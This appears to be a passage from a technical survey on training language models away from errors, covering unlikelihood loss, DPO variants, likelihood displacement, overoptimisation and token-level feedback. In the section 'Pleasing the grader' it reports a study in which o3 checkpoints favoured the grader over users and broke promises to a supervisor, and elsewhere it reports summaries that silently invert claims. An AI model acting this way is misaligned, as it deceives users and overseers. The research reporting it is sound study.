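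where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This formula has no starting model in it, which saves memory and computation, and its last term is ordinary likelihood training on the best translation. The human translation can be the negative here, whereas Feng and colleagues always treat human text as the best. Xu and colleagues had reason to allow this. One of their scoring models rated GPT-4's translations into English above the human ones 79% of the time.

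### Inserting chosen errors

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite good answers to include a chosen type of mistake, whereas random corruption doesn't target any particular type. The three types were correctness errors, such as a wrong fact or calculation; logic errors, such as a contradiction or an unsupported conclusion; and hallucinations, which are invented information. They then trained the model on the good and altered answers with KTO, a preference method that doesn't need matched pairs. The table shows scores before and after training with an equal mix of the three types.

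| Model | TruthfulQA | School mathematics (GSM) | Reasoning (BBH) | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 36.2 → 55.0 | 75.1 → 72.2 | 68.5 → 62.9 | 57.3 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 60.2 | 72.5 → 75.4 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 64.3 → 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.5 → 52.5 | 85.6 → 90.7 | 73.7 → 78.9 | 71.3 → 73.3 |

The same method with the dataset's original rejected answers gave averages of 58.4, 65.7 and 71.5, so inserting errors helped. But two of the seven scores come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. On the other five, Llama's average fell from 62.6 to 61.0. The 14-billion-parameter model hardly improved on TruthfulQA.

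Rao and colleagues argue that inserting the errors typical of a task improves performance on that task, but their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only partly support this. Of the single error types, hallucinations produced the best score on TruthfulQA, as expected, but also the best score on school mathematics. Inserting correctness errors, which include wrong calculations, lowered the mathematics score from 72.5 to 69.6. Asking for errors without naming a type already raised the overall average to 68.5, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the types.

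The amount of error also mattered. In a test with errors of no particular type, training on answers with a few errors gave an average of 66.4, compared with 68.5 for answers with many errors. Answers that were almost entirely wrong gave 64.4, about the same as no training. Hamdan and Yuret likewise found that implausible negatives helped less than near misses, although in their test even unrelated answers brought a clear gain. The lower average for answers with only a few errors suggests that a negative can also be too close to a good answer for the model to learn what is wrong with it. These levels describe how much of an answer is wrong rather than how much harm it would do, and no one graded the severity of the mistakes that the trained models still made.

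Inserted errors may also differ from a model's own errors. Rao and colleagues noticed that the answers with hallucinations were often much shorter, so a model can lower its loss on such examples by avoiding short answers, without learning to recognise hallucinations. The multiple-choice scores do not measure how often the model would have made the inserted mistakes in its own writing.

### When negatives damage good text

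Training can do harm if it keeps pushing down a negative to which the model already assigns very low probability. The probability of nearly every other output falls while that of the most probable output rises, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. The drop in the probability of "twice" in the medicine-label table is a small example. For models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect to easy negatives, whose gradients stay large and noisy even when the loss is small. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning, where a narrower range of outputs limits exploration. A rare but correct answer may then disappear along with the errors.

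Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn against predicting a whole training run from the effect of one update. They checked, at earlier points in training, whether the updates from positive and negative examples moved the model towards the responses it gave at the end. When training used only negative examples, the updates consistently did. In two common forms of reinforcement learning, the negative updates mainly offset the positive ones. In DPO, the role of negative updates changed during training, and on unfamiliar prompts they steered the model towards its final responses only in the later stages. Methods that adjusted the strength of negative updates by stage did better than the standard versions.

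Unlikelihood training does not keep pushing down outputs that are already rare, but it pushes hardest on tokens the model is sure of. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that the gradient for the other tokens contains the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 when the unwanted token has a probability of 99%. But the other tokens share only the remaining 1% of the probability, so the total push on them is 0.99 and the exact gradient stays bounded. The more serious danger is that the token the model favours may be right. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model away from flawed reasoning, points out that treating every probable token in that reasoning as a mistake would also penalise ordinary grammar and punctuation.

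A failed solution contains many correct steps. *Pivot-SD* (2026), a method for models that fill in masked text, therefore applies the unlikelihood loss only to selected tokens, so valid algebra elsewhere in the solution is not penalized. It checks only whether the final answer is correct, so a token selected in a failed solution may still be right.

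## Which errors does preference training remove, and which does it leave or create?

For most text, someone has to judge which of two outputs is better, and preference training uses these judgments to train the model. A rater who compares a medicine label with "hourly" to one with "daily" can reject the first without writing a label or explaining what is wrong.

### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns choices into scores. It gives each output a number, called its reward, and assumes that

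P(a rater chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. An output whose reward is 2.94 higher than another's wins 95% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues estimated the rewards with a reward model. They took a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and minimised −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over pairs that people had compared. They then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The full reward for an output y to a prompt x was

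R = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. On average, the second term is β times the KL divergence between the two, so it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. This stops the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model learned from.

There is an exact formula for the model that maximises this reward:

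π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the label model gives "hourly" a probability of 2%, and its reward is 2.94 below that of both correct words. With β = 1, its odds fall by a factor of e^2.94, or 19, and its probability falls to 0.11%. With β = 0.5 the factor is 361 and the probability falls to about 0.006%. The factor is the same however rare the error was at the start, but reinforcement learning, like energy-based fine-tuning, penalises an error directly only when the model samples it.

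### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives it from the formula for π*. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

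loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [change in log p(chosen) − change in log p(rejected)]

Both changes are relative to the starting model, so m is zero at first and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

The loss pushes log p(chosen) up and log p(rejected) down with equal strength, since its derivative with respect to each has magnitude β × σ(−m). Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so an update can widen the gap between the answers and still make the chosen one less likely. The push weakens as the gap widens, from half of β at the start to 5% of β once m reaches 2.94. Unlike the push from the unlikelihood loss, it does not weaken just because the rejected answer is rare.

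### The summarisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues showed that training on human preferences can improve on imitation. They used Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries, producing a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

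People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the figure was about 70%, or about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries. Labellers gave 45% of this larger model's summaries a perfect overall score of 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries.

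The feedback model scored higher on accuracy, coherence and coverage. The largest gain was in coverage, meaning that its summaries left out less of the important information. The experiment included no count of invented facts by severity.

The reward model detected some serious errors. The larger reward model scored the original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. The reward model was less reliable when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people chose that version 76.4% of the time.

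### Which errors fall?

More recent evidence suggests that the errors preference training reduces are those its pairs were built to expose. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, compared training on general human preferences with training on pairs chosen for factual accuracy. To make the factual pairs, they generated two similar summaries of each text and scored both with two automatic measures of factual consistency. They kept a pair only if the measures agreed on which summary was better, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and then trained on the rest with DPO.

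The table shows results on Reddit posts, using AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports the summary.

| Model | Before preference training | After training on general preferences | After training on factual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |

Training on general preferences lowered factual consistency in all three models by this measure. On a second measure, the score fell for two models and rose for GPT-J. These results differ from the 2020 experiment, where labellers rated accuracy higher after training on feedback, but that experiment used different models, training and measures.

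When ChatGPT sorted the remaining errors by type, wrong nouns, predicates and quantifiers were mostly less frequent after training on factual pairs, partly because the summaries left out details that might be wrong. In comparisons of overall quality, ChatGPT chose these summaries over those from general preference training only about 40% of the time. It often chose the others because they contained more detail.

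*TrueBrief* (2026) trained small models to summarise and similarly found that DPO worked best when the pairs covered both intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something that is not in the source. Rao and colleagues also got most of their best average scores from mixtures of error types.

*Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) applied DPO to nursing notes on heart failure. Extraneous content largely disappeared, and numerical inconsistencies became less frequent, though some remained. The remaining errors may have been among the more dangerous ones, because a wrong dose or heart rate can matter far more than an unnecessary sentence.

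### Why preferences lose severity

Suppose raters choose the correct text 95% of the time, whether the alternative contains a wrong date or an invented court ruling. The fitted reward gap is then log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for both errors. If each error starts with a probability of 2%, training at β = 1 lowers both to 0.11%, even though the invented ruling could cause someone to lose a lawsuit and the date may not matter.

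The severe error can get the smaller penalty. If raters can't check the ruling and choose the correct text only 80% of the time, the gap is 1.39 and the probability falls only to 0.51%. The fitted gap reflects how consistently raters choose one text over the other, which depends on both how easily they notice the problem and how much they care about it.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same argument using the examples of a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, both of which nearly every rater would reject. They add that real datasets usually contain only one judgment per pair, so the data don't show even the percentage of raters who prefer each response.

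They also prove that no algorithm that learns only which output is better can always find the model that its developer would most want. In their example, model A corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units, while model B makes two small improvements worth 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three prompts, so an algorithm that counts wins selects B. The problem arises only when training cannot produce a model that is best on every prompt, which is usually the case. In one DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the validation prompts that Whitfill and Slocum tracked was higher than at the start.

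Developers can work around this by repeating the medical pairs or giving them more weight. This adds information about severity that the comparisons don't contain, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Graded preferences and margins

Whitfill and Slocum's own solution is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse output with the better one. If w is that amount, their version of DPO minimises

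loss = (m − w)²

where m is the same quantity as in ordinary DPO. Each pair now has a target. In one of their examples, a rater gave 6.34 for replacing a meaningless error code with a full answer about data structures. In another, a rater gave 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". At β = 0.1, the loss would reach zero when the gap in log-probability had widened by 63 nats for the first pair, but by only 1.3 nats for the second.

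Whitfill and Slocum collected such amounts from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs. Raters reported that giving an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some advantage is expected, because only the first model had learned from amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on preference benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. The raters never paid, and the amounts they stated reflect only the harm they noticed.

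Another option is to add a margin, or offset, to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m − Δ)

A larger offset Δ requires a wider gap. Once m reaches 2.94, ordinary DPO pushes at only 5% of β, but with Δ set to 3 it still pushes at about half of β. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues describe several versions of this method in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Some use the same Δ for every pair, while Amini and colleagues set it from the difference between the two outputs' reward scores. Whitfill and Slocum object that these scores usually come from a reward model trained only on which output was preferred, so they contain no new information about severity. Setting Δ from a translator's severity grade, for example, would avoid this objection.

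Numerical ratings can also enter the loss directly. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed InfoNCA, which compares several responses and trains a model to match target shares proportional to exp(rating/α). With α = 1, ratings of 8 and 6 give target shares of 88% and 12%, while ratings of 8 and 2 give 99.8% and 0.2%. As α approaches zero, the higher-rated response's target share approaches 100% in both cases, and with two responses the method becomes DPO.

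With a 7-billion-parameter model and four rated responses to each prompt, InfoNCA beat DPO in evaluations by GPT-4, which had also supplied the ratings. Graded information may not fully explain the gain, since InfoNCA also used all four responses, while DPO usually uses only two. Feng and colleagues' gain from ranking automatic negatives is further evidence that information about the degree of error helps. None of these results shows that the worst errors became rarer.

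### When the good answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the two start with equal probabilities, and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 nats and the rejected one's by 10. The gap is then 8 nats. With β = 0.1, m is 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, although the chosen answer is about a seventh as likely as before.

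If each answer started at a probability of 30%, the chosen one is now at 4.1% and the rejected one at 0.001%. All other outputs together have risen from 40% to about 96%, and the loss does not measure whether those outputs are good.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it by training small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes" replaced it.

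One proposed explanation for this effect is the way models represent tokens. A token's score is the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may have little to do with why the chosen token was good.

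A made-up two-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain. Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (1, 1) and "Yes" (−1, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). Each unit step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

| Steps | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 83% | 4% | 13% | 0.644 |
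| 2 | 69% | 1% | 30% | 0.598 |
| 3 | 46% | 0.3% | 54% | 0.554 |

The loss improves at every step, but after three steps the most probable answer is the opposite of the chosen one.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other. Some of that probability went to harmful answers, which are a more serious error than a slightly worse refusal.

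Razin and colleagues developed a score to find the pairs responsible by comparing the model's internal vectors for the two answers. Chosen answers lost more probability during training in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this loss. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary likelihood training on the chosen answers also raised it, but by less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves models in general use, so displacement may often be harmless there.

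### Anchoring the good answer

Another remedy is to change the loss so that it depends on what happens to each answer separately. Besides InfoNCA, Chen and colleagues proposed noise contrastive alignment (NCA). For a preference pair, its loss is

loss = −log σ(f_c) − ½ × [log σ(−f_c) + log σ(−f_r)]

where f_c and f_r are β times the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term pushes the chosen answer up, and the others keep both answers from rising too far. The derivative with respect to f_c favours raising the chosen answer until f_c reaches log 2, whatever happens to the rejected one.

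D’Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed anchored preference optimization (APO), which has two main versions:

APO-zero loss = −σ(f_c) + σ(f_r)

APO-down loss = σ(f_c) − σ(f_c − f_r)

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. This makes sense when the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones. In UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model to be improved.

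The table applies the four losses to two ways of opening a gap of 8 nats, with β = 0.1.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | DPO | NCA | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no change | no change | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| up 2 nats | down 6 nats | 0.371 | 1.216 | −0.195 | −0.140 |
| down 2 nats | down 10 nats | 0.371 | 1.254 | −0.181 | −0.240 |

DPO's loss is the same in both cases. NCA and APO-zero have a lower loss when the chosen answer gains probability, but even their loss is lower in the last row than with no change. They therefore discourage displacement but do not rule it out. Chen and colleagues report that NCA trained more stably than InfoNCA and performed nearly as well.

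D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also changed the preference pairs. In their method, CLAIR, a stronger model makes small improvements to an answer from the model being trained. The revised answer becomes the chosen one, and the original becomes the rejected one. In one pair, the revision corrected a count of Parisian restaurants from 2 to 3 and kept most of the text. Other kinds of pairs can differ in length, tone and layout, and a model may learn those differences instead of the improvement.

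They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 32,000 pairs of each kind and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The model scored 41.45% before this training. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of 18 checkpoints, followed by the average over all 18.

| Source of the pairs | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions by GPT-4 Turbo (CLAIR) | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 |
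| Two of the model's own answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | +4.00 / +0.56 | +4.65 / +0.02 |
| Fresh answers by GPT-4 Turbo against the model's own | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 |

The revisions and the fresh answers both came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the difference between the first and last rows suggests that close matching matters. The best scores are somewhat inflated, because the same test was used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. On a later set of questions, CLAIR with APO-zero was still ahead of CLAIR with DPO, but only slightly, with a best result of 5.95 points against 5.05.

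Ye and colleagues also got better results from similar pairs, even with DPO. On news articles, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 when the paired summaries were nearly identical, and to 72.0 when they were very different. This does not necessarily contradict Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs cause displacement, because Ye and colleagues measured similarity in wording, which did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests. Nearly identical summaries can differ in an important fact, and refusals can be worded differently without differing in any important way.

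### Errors that become harder to notice

Preference training can also make an error more common. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) asked models to summarize documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. Each document had two versions, one with a claim that fitted what models believe and one with a claim that conflicted with it. The paper looked for silent inversion, in which the summary reports the opposite of what the document states without noting the change.

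The 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 did this for 6.2% of conflicting documents on safety-related subjects after supervised fine-tuning, and for 46.9% after DPO. Its share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, while hedged summaries, which warn the reader, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Correcting a false health claim can be helpful, but it misinforms someone who needs to know what the document claims.

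Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. Their experiments partly support this. When they rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summaries were preferred, the difference in faithfulness between the two versions of a document fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points. Removing the safety data from training reduced the overall difference much less, from 21.8 to 20.2 points, though it helped more on safety-related documents. Another method trained on the same preferences might learn the same habit, so DPO itself may not be the cause. In 4,592 responses to real posts containing health misinformation, models inverted the claim only twice and usually softened it instead.

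Models can also become worse at recognising their own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model that checked its own answers flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterwards, depending on the training data. Its accuracy improved, so some of the fall may be because DPO removed errors that were easy to recognise. But at the 44.7% rate, training must remove more than about 42% of all errors to reduce the number that go unflagged. The fall is consistent with OpenAI's report that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

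### Overoptimising the reward

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, and training against it favors outputs that it overrates. Suppose a model produces a bad output once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores that output 10 points above every other. By the formula for π*, the output's probability rises to 1.5% at β = 2 and to 69% at β = 1. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model can therefore turn a very rare error into the usual output.

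Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the penalty that limited optimisation. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgments. Optimising ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, stopped helping sooner and at a lower level of quality.

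DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it fits the same kind of preferences, so it can learn the same flaws. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimisation would appear in DPO and whether a slight decline in one of its own results was an example.

### Pleasing the grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what developers want, because the model then behaves just like one that follows its developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believe about the grader.

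They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users want single ones, and for the other copy, the documents stated the reverse. If the copies then write code in the style they associate with the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though it was less reliable for a model trained to please users.

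They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when two of those other parties conflicted with each other.

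In another experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
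| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify records, also showed a much larger difference at the late checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as later checkpoints learning more from the documents, and found that none accounted for the results. The run was not preference training, so the finding concerns reinforcement learning more broadly. However, a reward model is also a grader, and a model can learn to predict its judgments.

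Training on overt cheating strengthened the tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

An error rate measured in a test may not hold elsewhere for models like these. A tester who examined only the late o3 checkpoint that believed honesty was rewarded would have found that it broke 9% of its promises, and could not have predicted the 87% from that.

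## Can training target the exact words that were wrong?

A preference or a reward applies to a whole output and does not identify which words earned it. If one percentage in a financial answer is wrong and reinforcement learning penalises the answer, the penalty falls on every token. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up an average of 2.77% of each answer when the open model Qwen3-8B answered financial questions. At that rate, a penalty on the whole answer falls on about 35 other tokens for every hallucinated one. Over many samples, the penalties on correct tokens tend to cancel out, because those tokens also appear in answers that earn high rewards. A rare error appears in few samples, so the misplaced penalties it causes are less likely to cancel out.

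The blogger nostalgebraist raised this credit problem in a 2020 comment on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a LessWrong post about the summarisation experiment by Stiennon and colleagues. Reinforcement learning had to turn the reward model's single score for a summary into a judgment on each token, and nostalgebraist doubted that this indirect step was necessary. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a reader can see that "Canada" is the mistake. Annotators could mark such tokens, and training could lower their probability directly.

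Some faults, however, aren't in any particular word. Logan Zoellner, another commenter on the same post, later discussed a summary of *Frankenstein* by an OpenAI model. It followed the plot but left out the moral about a scientist who meddles with powers he can't control, and an annotator couldn't mark any one word for that omission. The summary also described Mary Shelley, the novel's author, rescuing a stranger from a sledge, an error that an annotator could easily mark.

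### Training with Annotations

Translators have already marked many thousands of errors in order to compare translation systems. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, were the first to fine-tune translation models directly on these MQM error spans. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), handles each part of a translation differently:

- On the text before the first error, it applies ordinary cross-entropy.
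- On each marked error, it applies the unlikelihood loss to the span as a whole, scaled by severity.
- On correct text after the first error, it applies no loss, because a model that avoids the error will rarely have to continue from it.

The loss for an error span is

loss = −w × log(1 − p_span)

where p_span is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens. The weight w is the error's MQM weight, except that a non-translation counts 5 instead of 25.

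In the paper's example, a system wrote "a blessing in disguise" where the correct translation was "a blessing in adversity". The model processes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Once it has written "dis", "guise" is the most reasonable continuation, so the mistake is in the first token. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.4 and then gives "guise" 0.95, so p_span is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The gradient with respect to a token's own score is w × p_span/(1 − p_span) × (1 − p), where p is that token's probability. For a minor error (w = 1), the table compares this gradient with the one from applying unlikelihood to each token separately.

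| Loss | Downward push on "dis" | Downward push on "guise" |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on each token | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Unlikelihood on the whole span | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The span loss pushes "dis" down 12 times as hard as "guise", while the token-by-token loss pushes hardest on "guise", which was not the error.

The same formula can also target the wrong token, because it pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose a translator marks "two tablets" as an error in a leaflet that should say "one tablet". If the model gave "two" a probability of 0.95 and "tablets" 0.4, because "pills" was also likely, training pushes 12 times as hard on "tablets" as on "two". The model can then lower its loss by writing "two pills", which is still the wrong dose.

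Long errors get a weaker push because p_span shrinks with every token. If every token has a probability of 0.7, each token in a ten-token major error gets about a sixteenth of the push on a one-token minor error, even though the major error has five times the severity weight.

### Results on translation

Zhang and colleagues pretrained two models with 602 million parameters each, one for English–German and one for Chinese–English. They fine-tuned these on annotated entries from the 2020 and 2021 WMT competitions. The entries included about 28,000 translations of 2,900 English texts and 31,000 translations of 3,100 Chinese texts. On average, marked errors covered 11% of the tokens in the German translations and 14% in the English ones.

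The table shows results when the training data also included human reference translations. Filtering means supervised fine-tuning on only the references and the entries without errors. In each DPO pair, the preferred translation is the one with the better total MQM score. MetricX, like COMET, measures quality automatically, but a lower MetricX score is better.

| Training | English–German MetricX | English–German COMET | Chinese–English MetricX | Chinese–English COMET |
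|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
| DPO | 3.564 | 0.442 | 4.063 | 0.113 |
| Filtering | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Unlikelihood on any translation with an error | 3.158 | 0.485 | 3.993 | 0.284 |
| TWA | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

TWA was clearly best for English–German. For Chinese–English, filtering and the whole-translation version of unlikelihood did almost as well as TWA, so knowing the errors' locations helped little. Without the references, DPO had a slightly better MetricX score than TWA in Chinese–English (4.072 against 4.091) but a much worse COMET score (0.113 against 0.277). MetricX may favour TWA because it was trained on the same 2020 and 2021 annotations. COMET was not, and TWA also has the best COMET score in the table for both language pairs.

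Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, without the references. For English–German, supervised fine-tuning on all the text gave a MetricX score of 3.573, where lower is better. Skipping the marked errors improved the score to 3.488, penalising them improved it to 3.325, and also ignoring the correct text after the first error improved it to 2.944. About 60% of the gain over supervised fine-tuning came from this last step, which adds no penalty. The step may work partly as a filter, since a translation with an early error then contributes little correct text. For Chinese–English, it left MetricX unchanged and slightly lowered COMET.

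When the researchers penalized the spans by lowering their log-likelihood instead of using unlikelihood, the English–German score worsened to 3.477 and the Chinese–English model lost most of its improvement over the base model.

All these scores are averages over a test set. Nobody counted the major errors before and after training, and no experiment removed the severity weights, so the results do not show whether a weight of 5 made major errors rarer.

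### Comparing severity weights

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared different error weights using reinforcement learning. An automatic evaluator called xCOMET marked errors in the model's translations and graded their severity, and each word received a reward according to its grade. The table shows the rewards they tried for English–French and the COMET scores they got. Supervised fine-tuning alone scored 86.01.

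| Correct word | Minor error | Major error | Critical error | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |

The MQM-style weights in the second row did little better than treating all errors alike, and neither beat supervised fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues attribute the last row's success to its gradual steps. But the values in the fourth row also double at each step and brought no gain on this measure, so the sign of the rewards must matter too. These are again average scores, and a fall in the number of critical errors could be too small to affect them.

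In a human evaluation on short texts, two translators rated reinforcement learning with word-level rewards about the same as with one reward per sentence. On a test set with longer texts, word-level rewards scored 82.6 out of 100, 2.3 points higher than one reward per sentence. The advantage was larger for longer texts, as expected from the credit problem.

### A reward for each sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports a more controlled test of whether the location of a reward matters. The researchers trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score to calculate the reward. One version of the model received a single reward at the end of each output. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the score. Apart from a constant, the sentence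 rewards add up to the single reward, so the two versions differed only in where the reward was given.

The researchers then sampled four outputs for each prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the worst one. These scores averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 with one per sentence. The sentence-level version also stayed more fluent. This is one of the few results on local feedback that measure bad outputs instead of typical ones, although the same scorer provided both the training rewards and the test scores.

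Wu and colleagues' second experiment, on answers to factual questions, partly answers the objection that some faults have no location. Annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or false text where it occurred, but judged missing information over the whole answer. The researchers then trained one reward model to score clauses for irrelevance and repetition, another to score sentences for false statements, and a third to score whole answers for missing information. The factual reward model rated 81.6% of sentences correct after the language model was trained on these scores, compared with 78.1% after training on ordinary preferences and 74.9% before either. Annotators comparing overall quality preferred the new model's answers 30.5% of the time and the preference-trained model's 24.5% of the time, and rated the other 45% ties.

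The rewards conflicted. Giving more weight to relevance made answers shorter but less factual, and removing the factuality reward led to many hallucinations. Developers can use the weights to choose which kind of error matters most, but errors of the same kind count equally, so a sentence with a wrong dose gets the same −1 for factuality as one with a wrong birthday.

### Removing one token and keeping the rest

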